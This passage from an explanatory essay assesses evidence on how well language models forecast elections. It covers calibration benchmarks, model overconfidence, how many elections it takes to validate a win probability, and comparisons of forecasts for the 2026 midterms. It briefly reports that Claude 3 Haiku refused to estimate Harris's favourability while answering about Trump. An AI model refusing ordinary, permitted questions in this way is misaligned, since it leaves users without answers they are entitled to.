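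The Claude models show some sign of remembering the outcomes of the most heavily traded questions. They did better on these than on the least traded ones before the cutoff but worse after it, when they scored 0.209 to 0.220 on the most traded third and 0.195 to 0.208 on the least traded third. The researchers suggest that prominent events are easy to remember and hard to predict. A Senate race is usually prominent, so the scores on the most traded questions after the cutoff are more relevant to an upcoming election. Those scores are close to the base rate's 0.216 on all the newer questions, though the base rate may be different for heavily traded ones.

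The politics group has too few questions to add much evidence: 64 for most models, and 48 for Sonnet 4.6 because the researchers could not read many of its answers. With 1,502 questions, the margin of error on a Brier score was about 0.01, so with 64 it should be about 0.05. The Claude models' scores, which range from 0.165 to 0.219, could therefore all come from equally good forecasters. The paper also gives no base rate for politics, so we can't tell whether even the best score, 0.165, is good.

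The benchmark has two other limits. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, so it isn't clear how much better a good forecaster could have done. Of the 1,152 newer questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered, 488 had resolved before that model's cutoff, so its training data may have included their outcomes.

### How often a 90% forecast comes true

A smaller benchmark gives more detail about calibration. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions that resolved on Kalshi in October and November 2025. The models saw the question and its resolution rules but no news, and the prompt told them to be calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate. Grouping its forecasts into five ranges gives the following record:

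| Stated probability | Average forecast | Share that happened | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 10% | 19% | 68 |
| 20% to 40% | 30% | 34% | 73 |
| 40% to 60% | 50% | 34% | 70 |
| 60% to 80% | 69% | 64% | 53 |
| Above 80% | 91% | 69% | 36 |

About 70% of the events that Claude rated very likely happened, as did about 20% of those it rated very unlikely. The gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance, even with only 36 forecasts.

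Nel summarises calibration with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bins. Claude's was 12 points. With about 30 forecasts in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average gap of around 6 points, so some of Claude's error is noise.

Claude scored 0.227, a little better than the 0.24 available from the base rate, and the other four models appeared to do far worse, with scores between 0.339 and 0.433. But these scores are hard to trust. The prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If those numbers had been its chances of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" nearly every time and been right on about 40% of the questions. It was right on 65%, so it must often have answered "no" and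 given its confidence in "no", the same confusion that affected Karkar and Chopra's scores.

This undermines Nel's most striking result, that events GPT-5.2 rated above 90% happened only 34% of the time. Another measure in the paper avoids most of the problem because it compares a model's confidence with its own yes-or-no answer. When the models were more than 90% sure, their answers were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 28%. A calibrated model would have been wrong less than 10% of the time. The models were therefore overconfident, but much less so than in the headline figures. It is unclear whether Claude was better calibrated than the other models or just followed the format more closely.

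### Adding news and market prices

The benchmark Prophet Arena gives models much more to work with. For *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (October 2025), its researchers collected forecasts from 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events before the outcomes were known. Each model received the same news articles, which GPT-4o had found by searching the web, along with the latest Kalshi prices. The paper highlights five of the models:

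| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 4.2 points |
| Market price | 0.187 | 6.9 points |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 4.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 4.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 6.7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 6.0 points |

The leading models were better calibrated than the market but not clearly more accurate, because the 0.003 difference between GPT-5 and the market price is smaller than the margin of error. Betting on the models' forecasts would also have lost money. The researchers calculated the return from betting a dollar on whichever side of each contract looked underpriced according to a model's forecast. GPT-5 did best of the five models, returning 94 cents per dollar.

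Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error on Prophet Arena was about a third of the newer Claude Opus 4.5's on KalshiBench, although both sets of questions came from Kalshi. Part of the difference is due to Prophet Arena's much larger sample, which makes its results less noisy. The news and prices given to the models probably explain more. In a smaller experiment on 100 events, the researchers gave models news, prices, both or neither, and forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. But the models can't simply have copied the price, because then their calibration would have matched the market's.

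Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market was more accurate in the final hours. The researchers attribute the market's late advantage to traders reacting faster to breaking news, and they left out forecasts from the last three hours. Because 76% of the events were sports, where "far off" may mean only a few days, the result does not show that a chatbot has an advantage months before an election.

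Only 7% of the events, about 96, were political. The researchers report that the overall pattern held when they weighted the categories more evenly, which is some evidence that sports did not produce it.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used more political questions. Lu tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving them summaries of up to 30 news articles per question. Each model forecast every question five times, and Lu scored the median. OpenAI's o3 did best on the main set of 334 questions, with a Brier score of 0.135. GPT-4o scored 0.188, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.274, which is worse than always answering 50%. Scores were similar on the other 130 questions, for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened so that later articles couldn't leak the answer.

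The main set has more than 80 questions each on politics and economics. Eleven of the 12 models did better on politics. o3 scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.128 and 0.174. This is encouraging, but Lu gives no base rates, so the political questions may just have been easier. The examples include when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and whether either candidate's net favourability would be above −8 on a certain date, but none is a forecast of who would win.

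Lu's calibration plots show the same kind of error as KalshiBench. The models were reasonably calibrated for events they considered less than 10% likely but overconfident about likely ones. GPT-4.1 was close to perfect calibration up to a predicted probability of about 70%, where its accuracy dropped sharply. Events that Qwen3-32B considered almost certain happened only half the time. These models were overconfident even when given news.

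Lu also had the models forecast by writing a fictional script, set on the day the question resolved, in which Nate Silver and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock discussed the outcome. Every model but one did worse on the main set, with o3's score worsening from 0.135 to 0.199.

The comparison with experts in the title of Lu's paper doesn't show who was better, because the experts answered only some of the questions in each of its two sets. Lu reports that expert forecasters scored 0.0225, far ahead of o3, but that is their median score across questions, which leaves out the few bad misses that make up most of an average Brier score. The experts' mean was 0.157, a little worse than o3's score. On the 130 later questions, the experts' mean was 0.122, better than o3's 0.138.

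### Forecasting systems against professionals

Metaculus' *FutureEval* continually compares AI and human forecasters. It has a leaderboard for models that all receive the same fixed prompt, and separate tournaments for bots that developers build. Developers usually add what *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a long research process with several prompts and tools. Using a scaffold is slower and more expensive than asking a chatbot.

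*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A gap at least this large would be very likely even if the teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

The points equal 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' probabilities for what actually happened. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 62%, a bot team 0.26 points behind would have given it 61.8%, and one 20 points behind would have given it 51%.

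A tie like this doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. For the spring comparison, in which professionals answered 99 questions, Metaculus estimated that the true difference could be anywhere from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. In the summer results, four of the ten professionals also ranked above every bot.

Most bots are much worse than the top ten. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 55% instead of 62%. Combining a language model with a search engine is therefore not enough to make a system forecast like a professional.

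The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, shows the same improvement at the top. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system had come third in the spring.) When the cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A simpler bot run by Metaculus, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, had come 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

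ForecastBench compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the two were probably level. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this. Among other complaints, it argues that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from databases, whereas its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data.

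None of these rankings measures calibration directly, but a logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a system that scores about as well as professionals is unlikely to be badly overconfident. To learn how often events happen when one of these systems assigns them a 62% chance, we would need its forecasts grouped by stated probability, as in the KalshiBench table.

### What models predicted about Harris and Trump

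Models can also be wrong about particular candidates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared answers from nine model set-ups with five ordinary polls from July to October. Cen and colleagues had collected the answers daily during the 2024 campaign, asking what percentages of voters would tell an exit poll that they viewed a candidate favourably and unfavourably.

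All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability, by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points. The median prediction was about 60%, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged well above 80%, although voters were almost evenly divided in the polls. The predictions for Trump were mostly off by 5 to 10 points, too high compared with some polls and too low compared with others. The polls covered adults, registered voters or likely voters rather than people who had just voted, but this difference can't explain errors of 30 points.

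Models that could search the internet changed their answers more often but still overestimated Harris, even though polls were available online. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with internet access came closest to the polls. The results leave out models that refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, answered about Trump but refused to answer about Harris.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included a decade of varied coverage of Trump but much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. If so, the same problem could affect any little-known challenger. They also warn against treating the result as the models' own political preference, since the models were asked what voters thought.

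This study measures predictions of opinion, not chances of winning, and many people vote for a candidate they dislike because they dislike the other one more. The result is still relevant because a mistaken view of the electorate can distort a forecast. If the forecast lead has a standard deviation of 4 points, a model that wrongly adds 5 points to a candidate's lead would turn an even race into an 89% chance of winning. But a model that uses an actual polling average doesn't have to infer what voters think, and the models in this study date from 2024.

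### Scores on elections alone

KalshiBench has a category of 24 election questions, only five of which resolved as "yes". A constant forecast of 21% would have had a Brier score of 0.165 on them, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.172. Claude picked the right answer on 18 questions, and always answering "no" would have been right on 19. Nel lists elections among the subjects on which the models perform well, and Claude's score there is better than its overall 0.227, but the small share of "yes" outcomes made these questions easier to score well on.

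Claude's good score is no evidence of skill, because the constant forecast scored within 0.007 of it. The result doesn't show that Claude is bad at forecasting elections either, since the margin of error with 24 questions is around 0.08, far larger than that difference.

In the round without polls, Wheeler's ten chatbots had Brier scores between 0.006 and 0.10 for the House in the 2026 midterms. For the Senate, the six that favoured the Republicans scored between 0.30 and 0.42. Two results from the same night aren't enough to show whether any of the chatbots was calibrated.

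### Whether general results carry over to elections

Few tests have scored language models on elections themselves, so anyone who wants to use the models on elections has to rely partly on results from other subjects. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because weighing evidence, starting from a base rate and avoiding excessive confidence help on almost any question, and systems that now compete with professionals have done well across many subjects. Elections also have some advantages for forecasting, since the date is fixed, the result is usually clear, and forecasters have polls, past results and often a market price. Lu's models did better on politics than on economics, and Prophet Arena's results held up when its researchers changed the mix of categories.

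The main objection is that most questions in these tests are unlike elections. Many ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and the answer is usually "no", so a model can do well by learning that most proposed changes don't happen. This doesn't help it forecast a governor's race, where one of the candidates has to win.

The KalshiBench table shows how this affects calibration. About 40% of its questions resolved as "yes", and Claude's forecasts of around 50% came true only 34% of the time. Suppose Claude gives each candidate in a two-way race a 50% chance. Correcting both forecasts using that record would give each candidate a 34% chance, leaving a 32% chance that nobody wins. Correcting high probabilities this way has a similar problem. We can reasonably suspect that a 91% chance from a bare prompt is too high, but we can't assume that such candidates win 69% of the time.

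Most test questions have unrelated outcomes, but races held on the same day share a national polling error. A system might be calibrated over hundreds of unrelated questions and still give too little weight to this shared error.

Both good and bad results are harder to apply to current systems because the models tested are old. The models that overestimated Harris's favourability are more than two years old, and the best bots have since gone from 20 points behind professionals to roughly level, so current systems can't be assumed to be as poor as those from 2024. But there have been few elections on which to test a new system's calibration, and Li and colleagues' results don't support the idea that a newer model is automatically better when given only the question.

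The amount of polling also matters. In a presidential race, a model can read dozens of polls and a heavily traded market price. Good performance there would show that it uses this information well, but it might do much worse on a state legislative race with no polls and two local news articles. Prophet Arena's forecasts were worst when the models had neither news nor prices, so tests that supplied only the question may be the closest comparison for such a race. An independent forecast would be most useful in races without polls or markets.

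The best results come from systems built for forecasting, but most people who ask about an election use a bare prompt. Only the best bots tied with professionals, and developers had built even the weaker bots for forecasting. Someone who pastes a few articles about the governor's race into a chatbot can't assume that its 62% is as reliable as a forecast from one of the top ten bots, even if the same language model produced both. A test like Lu's is closer to what that person is doing. The models in it read news summaries and still gave probabilities that were too high for likely events.

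## How many elections it takes to check a win probability

We can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but no instrument measures a candidate's chance of winning. After the governor's race we know whether the incumbent won, but not whether the incumbent's chance was 45%, 62% or 80%, because the incumbent could have won in any of those cases. We can't infer the chance from the margin either, since strong favourites sometimes win narrowly.

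Checking the 62% against reality therefore takes many forecasts and many results, and most countries don't hold elections often.

### A century of presidential elections

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a skilled forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who picks presidents by flipping a coin. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, the coin flips are unrelated to the forecaster's predictions, and each election is independent of the last.

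| How often the forecaster picks the winner | Elections until the forecaster is 95% likely to be ahead | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matches the record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had picked three of the last four winners. After one election, a forecaster that accurate has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the coin, a 12.5% chance of being behind it, and a 50% chance of being level with it.

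Those figures count correct picks. To compare probabilities, Grimmer and colleagues imagined that the favourite has an 89% chance in every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A perfect forecaster, who always states 89%, would need 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always states 50%. The same forecaster would need 204 years against someone who always states 75%, and 2,588 years against someone who always states 85%.

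The last figure is less strange than it looks. When two forecasters each repeat one number, the Brier score favours whichever number is closer to the share of favourites that won. The midpoint between 85% and 89% is 87%, so the better forecaster is ahead only if more than 87% of the favourites win. With a true rate of 89%, luck will often push the share below 87% until there have been several hundred elections. (The paper says that the average absolute error gives the same results, but its own formula doesn't support this. By that measure the higher number wins whenever more than half of the favourites do, so a forecaster who stated 99% would usually beat the one who was right.)

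Real elections are harder to learn from than these imaginary ones, because voters, polls and forecasting methods all change over a century. A chatbot's developer will probably replace it before the next presidential election, so the same chatbot is unlikely to be available for all twenty-four.

### Why 435 races can count as five

Presidential elections are rare, but a midterm tests forecasts in 435 House races and about 35 Senate races. However, the errors in those forecasts are related. In The Highland County Press' *Prediction markets missed Brazil; U.S. midterms are the big test*, Thomas Rietz, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, compares the Senate to a weather forecast. If four neighbouring cities each have a 25% chance of rain, it won't usually rain in exactly one of them, because a band of showers will hit all four or miss all four.

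The 2026 Senate forecasts show how large this effect can be. Morris and Marriner reported on Election Day that Democrats led in seven Republican-held seats, but that a polling error like that of 2020 or 2024 would erase the lead in four of them. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris as saying that Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years. A single national error decided all four seats, so calling all four correctly counts as roughly one correct forecast.

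Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose a forecaster predicts *N* races on each of *T* election nights, and every pair of races on the same night has a correlation of *r* in whether the forecast turns out right. If σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − r)/(NT) + σ²r/T.

More races per night shrink the first term but do nothing to the second, which only more nights can reduce. For one night, the two terms add up to σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. With *n* independent races, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of races, the number of independent ones that would be as informative as the night's *N*:

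n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Correlation *r* | 35 Senate races count as | 435 House races count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 435 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

The effective number of races never exceeds 1/*r*, however many races there are. With a correlation of 0.2, the effective number for the whole House is only half a race higher than for the Senate. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and estimating *r* well would take many elections.

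The formula can underestimate how much evidence a set of races provides, because it assumes the same correlation between every pair. A national miss in the Democrats' favour helps Democratic favourites and hurts Republican ones, so these errors partly cancel if the list contains similar numbers of both. In other respects the formula overestimates the evidence. Many House seats are so safe that forecasting them correctly is almost no evidence of skill, and Grimmer and colleagues point out that splitting states into counties would only raise the correlation.

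They also tested the value of state results by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulating thousands of years of elections from it. They then measured how many elections it would take to distinguish that model from four rival forecasts. This took 14 to 22 elections when they scored the forecasts state by state with the Brier score, but from 39 to more than 1,000 when they scored only the error in the predicted electoral votes. State results therefore help, but 14 elections still take 56 years, and that figure was for distinguishing the true model from FiveThirtyEight's outdated forecast for 2016. A forecaster can also be better on the average state but worse at predicting who becomes president, because a few large swing states matter far more than the rest.

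### How long it takes to expose a bad 80%

Chatbot users usually benefit more from knowing whether candidates given an 80% chance win about 80% of the time than from knowing whether the chatbot predicts winners better than a coin flip.

Suppose we suspect that only 65% of them win. We count the winners and reject the 80% if the count is too far from what it implies. We accept a 5% risk of rejecting a forecast that is actually right, and we want an 80% chance of catching the error if the true rate is 65% (statisticians call this chance the *power* of the test). The usual approximation for the number of independent contests is

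n = [(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 63,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Out of 63 candidates, we would expect about 50 to win if the 80% is right and 41 if the true rate is 65%. We would reject the 80% if 44 or fewer won, or if 57 or more did.

If the correlation is 0.2, one night of congressional races provides at most about as much information as five independent contests, so the test takes roughly 13 nights. Congressional elections come every two years, so that would span 24 years. This assumes that hundreds of candidates get an 80% forecast each time. If only eight do, each night provides as much information as 3.3 independent contests, and the test takes 19 nights.

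| True winning rate of "80%" candidates | Independent contests | Election nights, at five contests each |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 106 |
| 70% | 137 | 28 |
| 65% | 63 | 13 |
| 50% | 17 | 4 |

A few elections can expose only a very bad forecaster. This is why the clearest evidence of overconfidence in language models comes from general questions. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 made 36 forecasts above 80%. These were enough to show that such forecasts were too high, because the gap between them and how often the events happened was 22 points, and most of the questions were largely unrelated.

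### Scoring the margin instead of the winner

*Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024) accepts most of this argument but says it goes too far. Gelman's main objection is that Grimmer and colleagues compare forecasters with a coin only on who wins, when forecasters also predict the margin. In 1984 and 1996, nobody who followed the campaign would have called the race a coin flip, and models based on the economy and past votes correctly predicted clear winners. A coin compares well with forecasters mainly because most presidential elections since 2000 have been close.

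Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, makes a similar point about states in the same discussion. Someone flipping a coin would sometimes give Wyoming to the Democrats, and one such mistake would outweigh anything they could gain in the close states.

Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who started in 1980 and was right 85% of the time would need, on average, until 2028 to show better accuracy than a coin flip. A pundit who already knew the obvious results would be even harder to beat. But this calculation is still based only on whether the forecaster picks the winner, so it doesn't answer Gelman's objection.

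Checking the margins of victory can take far fewer races than counting winners. With a standard deviation of 4 points, an 80% chance corresponds to a lead of 3.4 points. If the forecaster has badly underestimated polling error and the true standard deviation is 8.7 points, the same lead gives only a 65% chance. A test of how far the margins fall from their forecasts would detect the underestimate after about six independent races, while the test that counts winners needs 63 for the same 5% risk and 80% power.

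The saving is smaller if the forecaster has the standard deviation right but always overstates the favourite's lead by 1.8 points. That mistake also turns a true 65% chance into a stated 80%, and detecting it takes about 38 races. Both race counts assume that errors follow a bell curve. Races on the same night share a national error, so getting even six independent races would take several elections.

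Gelman also argues that we can reject some forecasts because of their methods. Some models gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. Researchers had known for decades that polls miss by more than their sampling error, so we could tell that 99% was too high without waiting for the result. Gelman also found mathematical problems in a forecast in October 2020, before the election.

Rajiv Sethi, an economist who studies prediction markets, suggests testing each forecast by giving a simulated trader a budget and having it buy or sell whenever the forecast's probabilities differ from market prices. The trader's profit measures how good the forecast was compared with the market. Sethi suspects that a trader who treated elections as coin flips would lose very large sums.

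Gelman is right that good forecasts beat a coin flip, at least when we include elections that aren't close. But he agrees with Grimmer and colleagues that we can't rank the reasonable forecasts, including the one he works on for The Economist, by election results alone. Poll-based forecasts came closer to the presidential vote in 2008 and 2012, and the average of forecasts based on the economy and incumbency came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, their average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. Judging whether a 62% win probability should have been 70% requires a similarly fine distinction.

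### How much of this helps with a bare prompt

A chatbot asked only for a candidate's chances usually gives just a percentage, so there is no margin to score. The user can also ask for an expected margin and a standard deviation before the vote and save the answer. Scoring them afterwards would show whether the chatbot's estimates of the race and of polling error are sound. The result would be evidence about the percentage only if the percentage follows from that margin and standard deviation.

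Judging a chatbot's forecast by its assumptions helps even less. FiftyPlusOne describes how it weights polls and estimates errors, so a critic can object to a particular step. A chatbot may explain its answer, but it may give a different explanation on the next run, and neither necessarily describes how it arrived at the number. The consistency checks described earlier are the nearest substitute, since they too can expose a bad forecast before the election.

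Sethi's trading test needs only probabilities and market prices, so it works with a bare prompt. Someone could ask a chatbot for a percentage every day and simulate the trades. But a chatbot that leaned toward the Democrats in every race would have made money across the races in 2026, whether or not it had judged them well individually. Its profits would be spread over many races but would come mostly from one lucky bet on the national result.

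### Who forecast the 2026 midterms best

The midterms of November 2026 provided results in hundreds of races, and within days several analysts disagreed about which forecasts had done best. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported that markets had largely beaten late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Boniello (2026), in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*, reported that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, had boasted that prediction-market favourites won 479 of the first 487 races. Silver replied that the better election models had been more confident of the result than the markets, and had reached that confidence sooner.

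Mansour's 98% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most of those seats were safe. In tests on past elections, the favourite won in 96.2% of FiftyPlusOne's House forecasts. Like any accuracy figure, the 98% also doesn't measure calibration.

FiftyPlusOne graded its own forecasts against its competitors'. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, gives these final chances for Democratic control of each chamber:

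| Forecaster | House | Brier score | Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

With one result per chamber, this ranking only orders the forecasters by their confidence in the Democrats. Morris mistakenly treats the scores as a measure of calibration and writes that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0. A forecaster scores 0 only by being both certain and right. If Democrats truly had a 79% chance of winning the Senate, a forecaster who said 79% would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.166 on average (0.79 × 0.21). Morris acknowledges that small differences in method could have put any of these forecasters first.

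Morris also reports that his model's forecast for control of Congress beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August. Every day's forecast was about the same two results. Because the Democrats won, whichever forecast gave them the higher probability on a given day scored better that day. In the formula above, the correlation is close to 1, so the 95 days count as about one.

The New York Times independently compared prediction markets and forecasts on individual races. For most of the campaign, the markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and other indicators, according to the Times finding quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better near Election Day, when the Times judged that polls and forecasts had become stale. According to Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*,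 the analysis ranked his model, FiftyPlusOne, first over the whole campaign, and the markets beat it on individual races only in the final days. FiftyPlusOne's own grading, which used six measures, had ranked it second to Silver Bulletin.

In *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026), the mathematician Mark McClure also found that the markets had a late advantage. He scored Polymarket and Silver's model on 415 House races, using forecasts from the day before the vote. Polymarket had the better Brier score, 0.0249 to the model's 0.0285. To estimate the uncertainty, he repeatedly drew 415 races at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference each time. The gap was about 1.5 standard errors, which he rightly calls an advantage but not a decisive one.

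Even that probably overstates the evidence, because drawing races one at a time treats them as independent, and McClure's results suggest they weren't. The three largest differences between the two forecasts were all in North Carolina. The scores were almost identical in 289 of the 415 districts, so the result depended on the other 126.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) found that its superforecasters beat Polymarket across 16 races, with a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still uncalled. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Almost three-quarters of the 0.015 gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of which Democrats won. The superforecasters did better in each because they were more optimistic about the Democrats, giving them a 52% chance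 in Iowa, 85% in Ohio and 84% in Michigan, while Polymarket gave them 43%, 74% and 75%.

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that Democrats did better than their polls almost everywhere, which raised the scores of forecasters who leaned toward them. If the polls had missed by as much in the other direction, those forecasters could have finished near the bottom using the same methods.

The competitors also weren't independent. Several political scientists told Croucher (2026) that market prices largely reflect the polls (*Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*). Christopher Wlezien and Robert Erikson, whose research Gelman's post quotes, found that recent prices mostly follow the polls and add nothing to the prediction when polls are available. A chatbot that reads polls and prices uses the same information, so its success in 2026 would be weak evidence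 of its own skill.

### Upsets abroad and the case for pooling countries

The markets did worse in several other elections in 2026. On the morning of Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October, Polymarket gave Flávio Bolsonaro an 81% chance of winning. *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won by 51.8% to 48.2%. *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting upsets in Serbia and Wisconsin, where the favourites' chances had reached as high as 90%, and an apparent miss on Israel's next prime minister. The Wisconsin favourite was Francesca Hong, in the Democratic primary for governor, and Grigera Naón (2026) notes that the markets had agreed with the polls.

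A list of upsets can't show that the markets were miscalibrated, because the journalists chose these elections after seeing the results. If calibrated markets gave the favourite an 85% chance in each of 40 elections in a year, we should expect about six upsets. We would need all 40 results to judge the prices. The Irish Times headlined a 2026 article *Lula’s shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed*, and Landymore concedes that a single upset doesn't make markets useless.

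Brazil's price does look doubtful for another reason, of the kind Gelman had in mind. *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发，预测市场80%胜率翻车*, 张's Chinese account of a Bloomberg column, reports that one final poll had Bolsonaro ahead by 50.5% to 49.5% and another had the candidates level. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a one-point lead gives a 60% chance of winning, and an 80% chance requires a lead of 3.4 points. Traders must have expected Bolsonaro to beat his polls by at least 2 points, or thought that the polls were unusually accurate. They had some basis for expecting him to beat his polls, since observers in Brazil were used to the Bolsonaro family doing so. But less than $32 million was traded on Polymarket as the price rose from 64% to 80% between the two rounds, and Brazil had blocked access to the site, so few of the traders can have been Brazilian voters.

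Larger collections of prices show a different fault. The Highland County Press describes a working paper by Rietz and his colleague Thomas Gruca, who found that Kalshi contracts priced to win one time in five had won less than 1.5% of the time. Prices in 44 election markets run by the University of Iowa matched the results much more closely. If the Kalshi result holds up, its prices gave long shots too much of a chance, whereas the upsets in Brazil and Serbia suggest that markets gave them too little. (Several contracts can concern the same race, so the Kalshi sample may also be smaller than it looks.)

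Combining elections from many countries is the most obvious way to get a bigger sample. A polling error in Brazil has little to do with one in Serbia, so 63 national elections in different countries would count as nearly 63 independent contests. Dozens of countries vote in a typical year, so a test that takes 24 years of congressional elections might take only two or three years of national elections. This suits language models especially well because one model can answer the same request about every country before its developer replaces it, while a team that builds poll-based models would need data and a new model for each country.

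The drawback is that the elections differ. Gelman notes that forecasters can predict US presidential elections to within a few points before the campaign begins, but that this isn't true of every country or kind of election. In a parliamentary system, who becomes prime minister may depend on negotiations between parties after the vote. Three days after Israel's polls closed, traders at Kalshi and Polymarket still disagreed about who would get the job. Language models also have access to far more text about American candidates than about Serbian ones.

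A chatbot could be overconfident in countries with few polls and underconfident in countries with many. In a pooled test, these errors could cancel out, so that 80% of the candidates it gave an 80% chance won. Pooling only similar contests, such as two-candidate races with recent polls, reduces this problem but also shrinks the sample. A good result on such a pool would be reasonable evidence about the chatbot's probabilities for governor's races with polls, but much weaker evidence about its probabilities for races with no polls.

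## Running a test that would justify relying on the numbers

Suppose a newsroom wants to publish a chatbot's win probabilities for candidates in governor's races that have recent polls. Published tests cover very few elections, so the newsroom has to run its own. It should make nearly every decision about the test before the vote, because afterwards it could easily pick the races, date or scoring method that makes the chatbot look best.

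### Deciding what to claim

The newsroom could be testing any of three claims:

- **The chatbot is calibrated.** About 70% of the candidates it gives a 70% chance go on to win.
- **It beats a baseline.** Its Brier score is better than that of some simpler forecast.
- **It adds information.** Someone who already has the polls and the market price can forecast better with the chatbot's number than without it.

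One of these claims can be true when the other is false. For example, an overconfident chatbot would be poorly calibrated, but it might still add information if it reads local newspapers that no trader reads.

Each claim needs a pass mark. For calibration, the newsroom might require that the average forecast in every group be within 5 percentage points of the group's actual winning rate. The test also needs enough contests for a bad forecaster to fail, which usually means pooling results from many election nights.

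### Choosing the races

The newsroom should list the races by a rule, such as every governor's race with two major candidates and at least two polls in October. It should score one candidate per race, such as the candidate from the party that holds the office. Scoring both would count every race twice and force the base rate to 50%.

The test should report safe and close races separately, because a chatbot can get an excellent average score from safe seats alone. In back-tests, FiftyPlusOne calls a race a toss-up if the leader's chance is below 65%. Outside the toss-ups, its model has never picked the wrong Senate winner and has missed only eight House races, so safe races provide little evidence about which forecaster is better.

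Whatever the threshold for a close race, it should be based on a comparison forecast made before the vote, not on the final margin. Favourites win only about half of the races that end within a point or two, so any forecaster, however good, would look overconfident on them.

### Freezing the method

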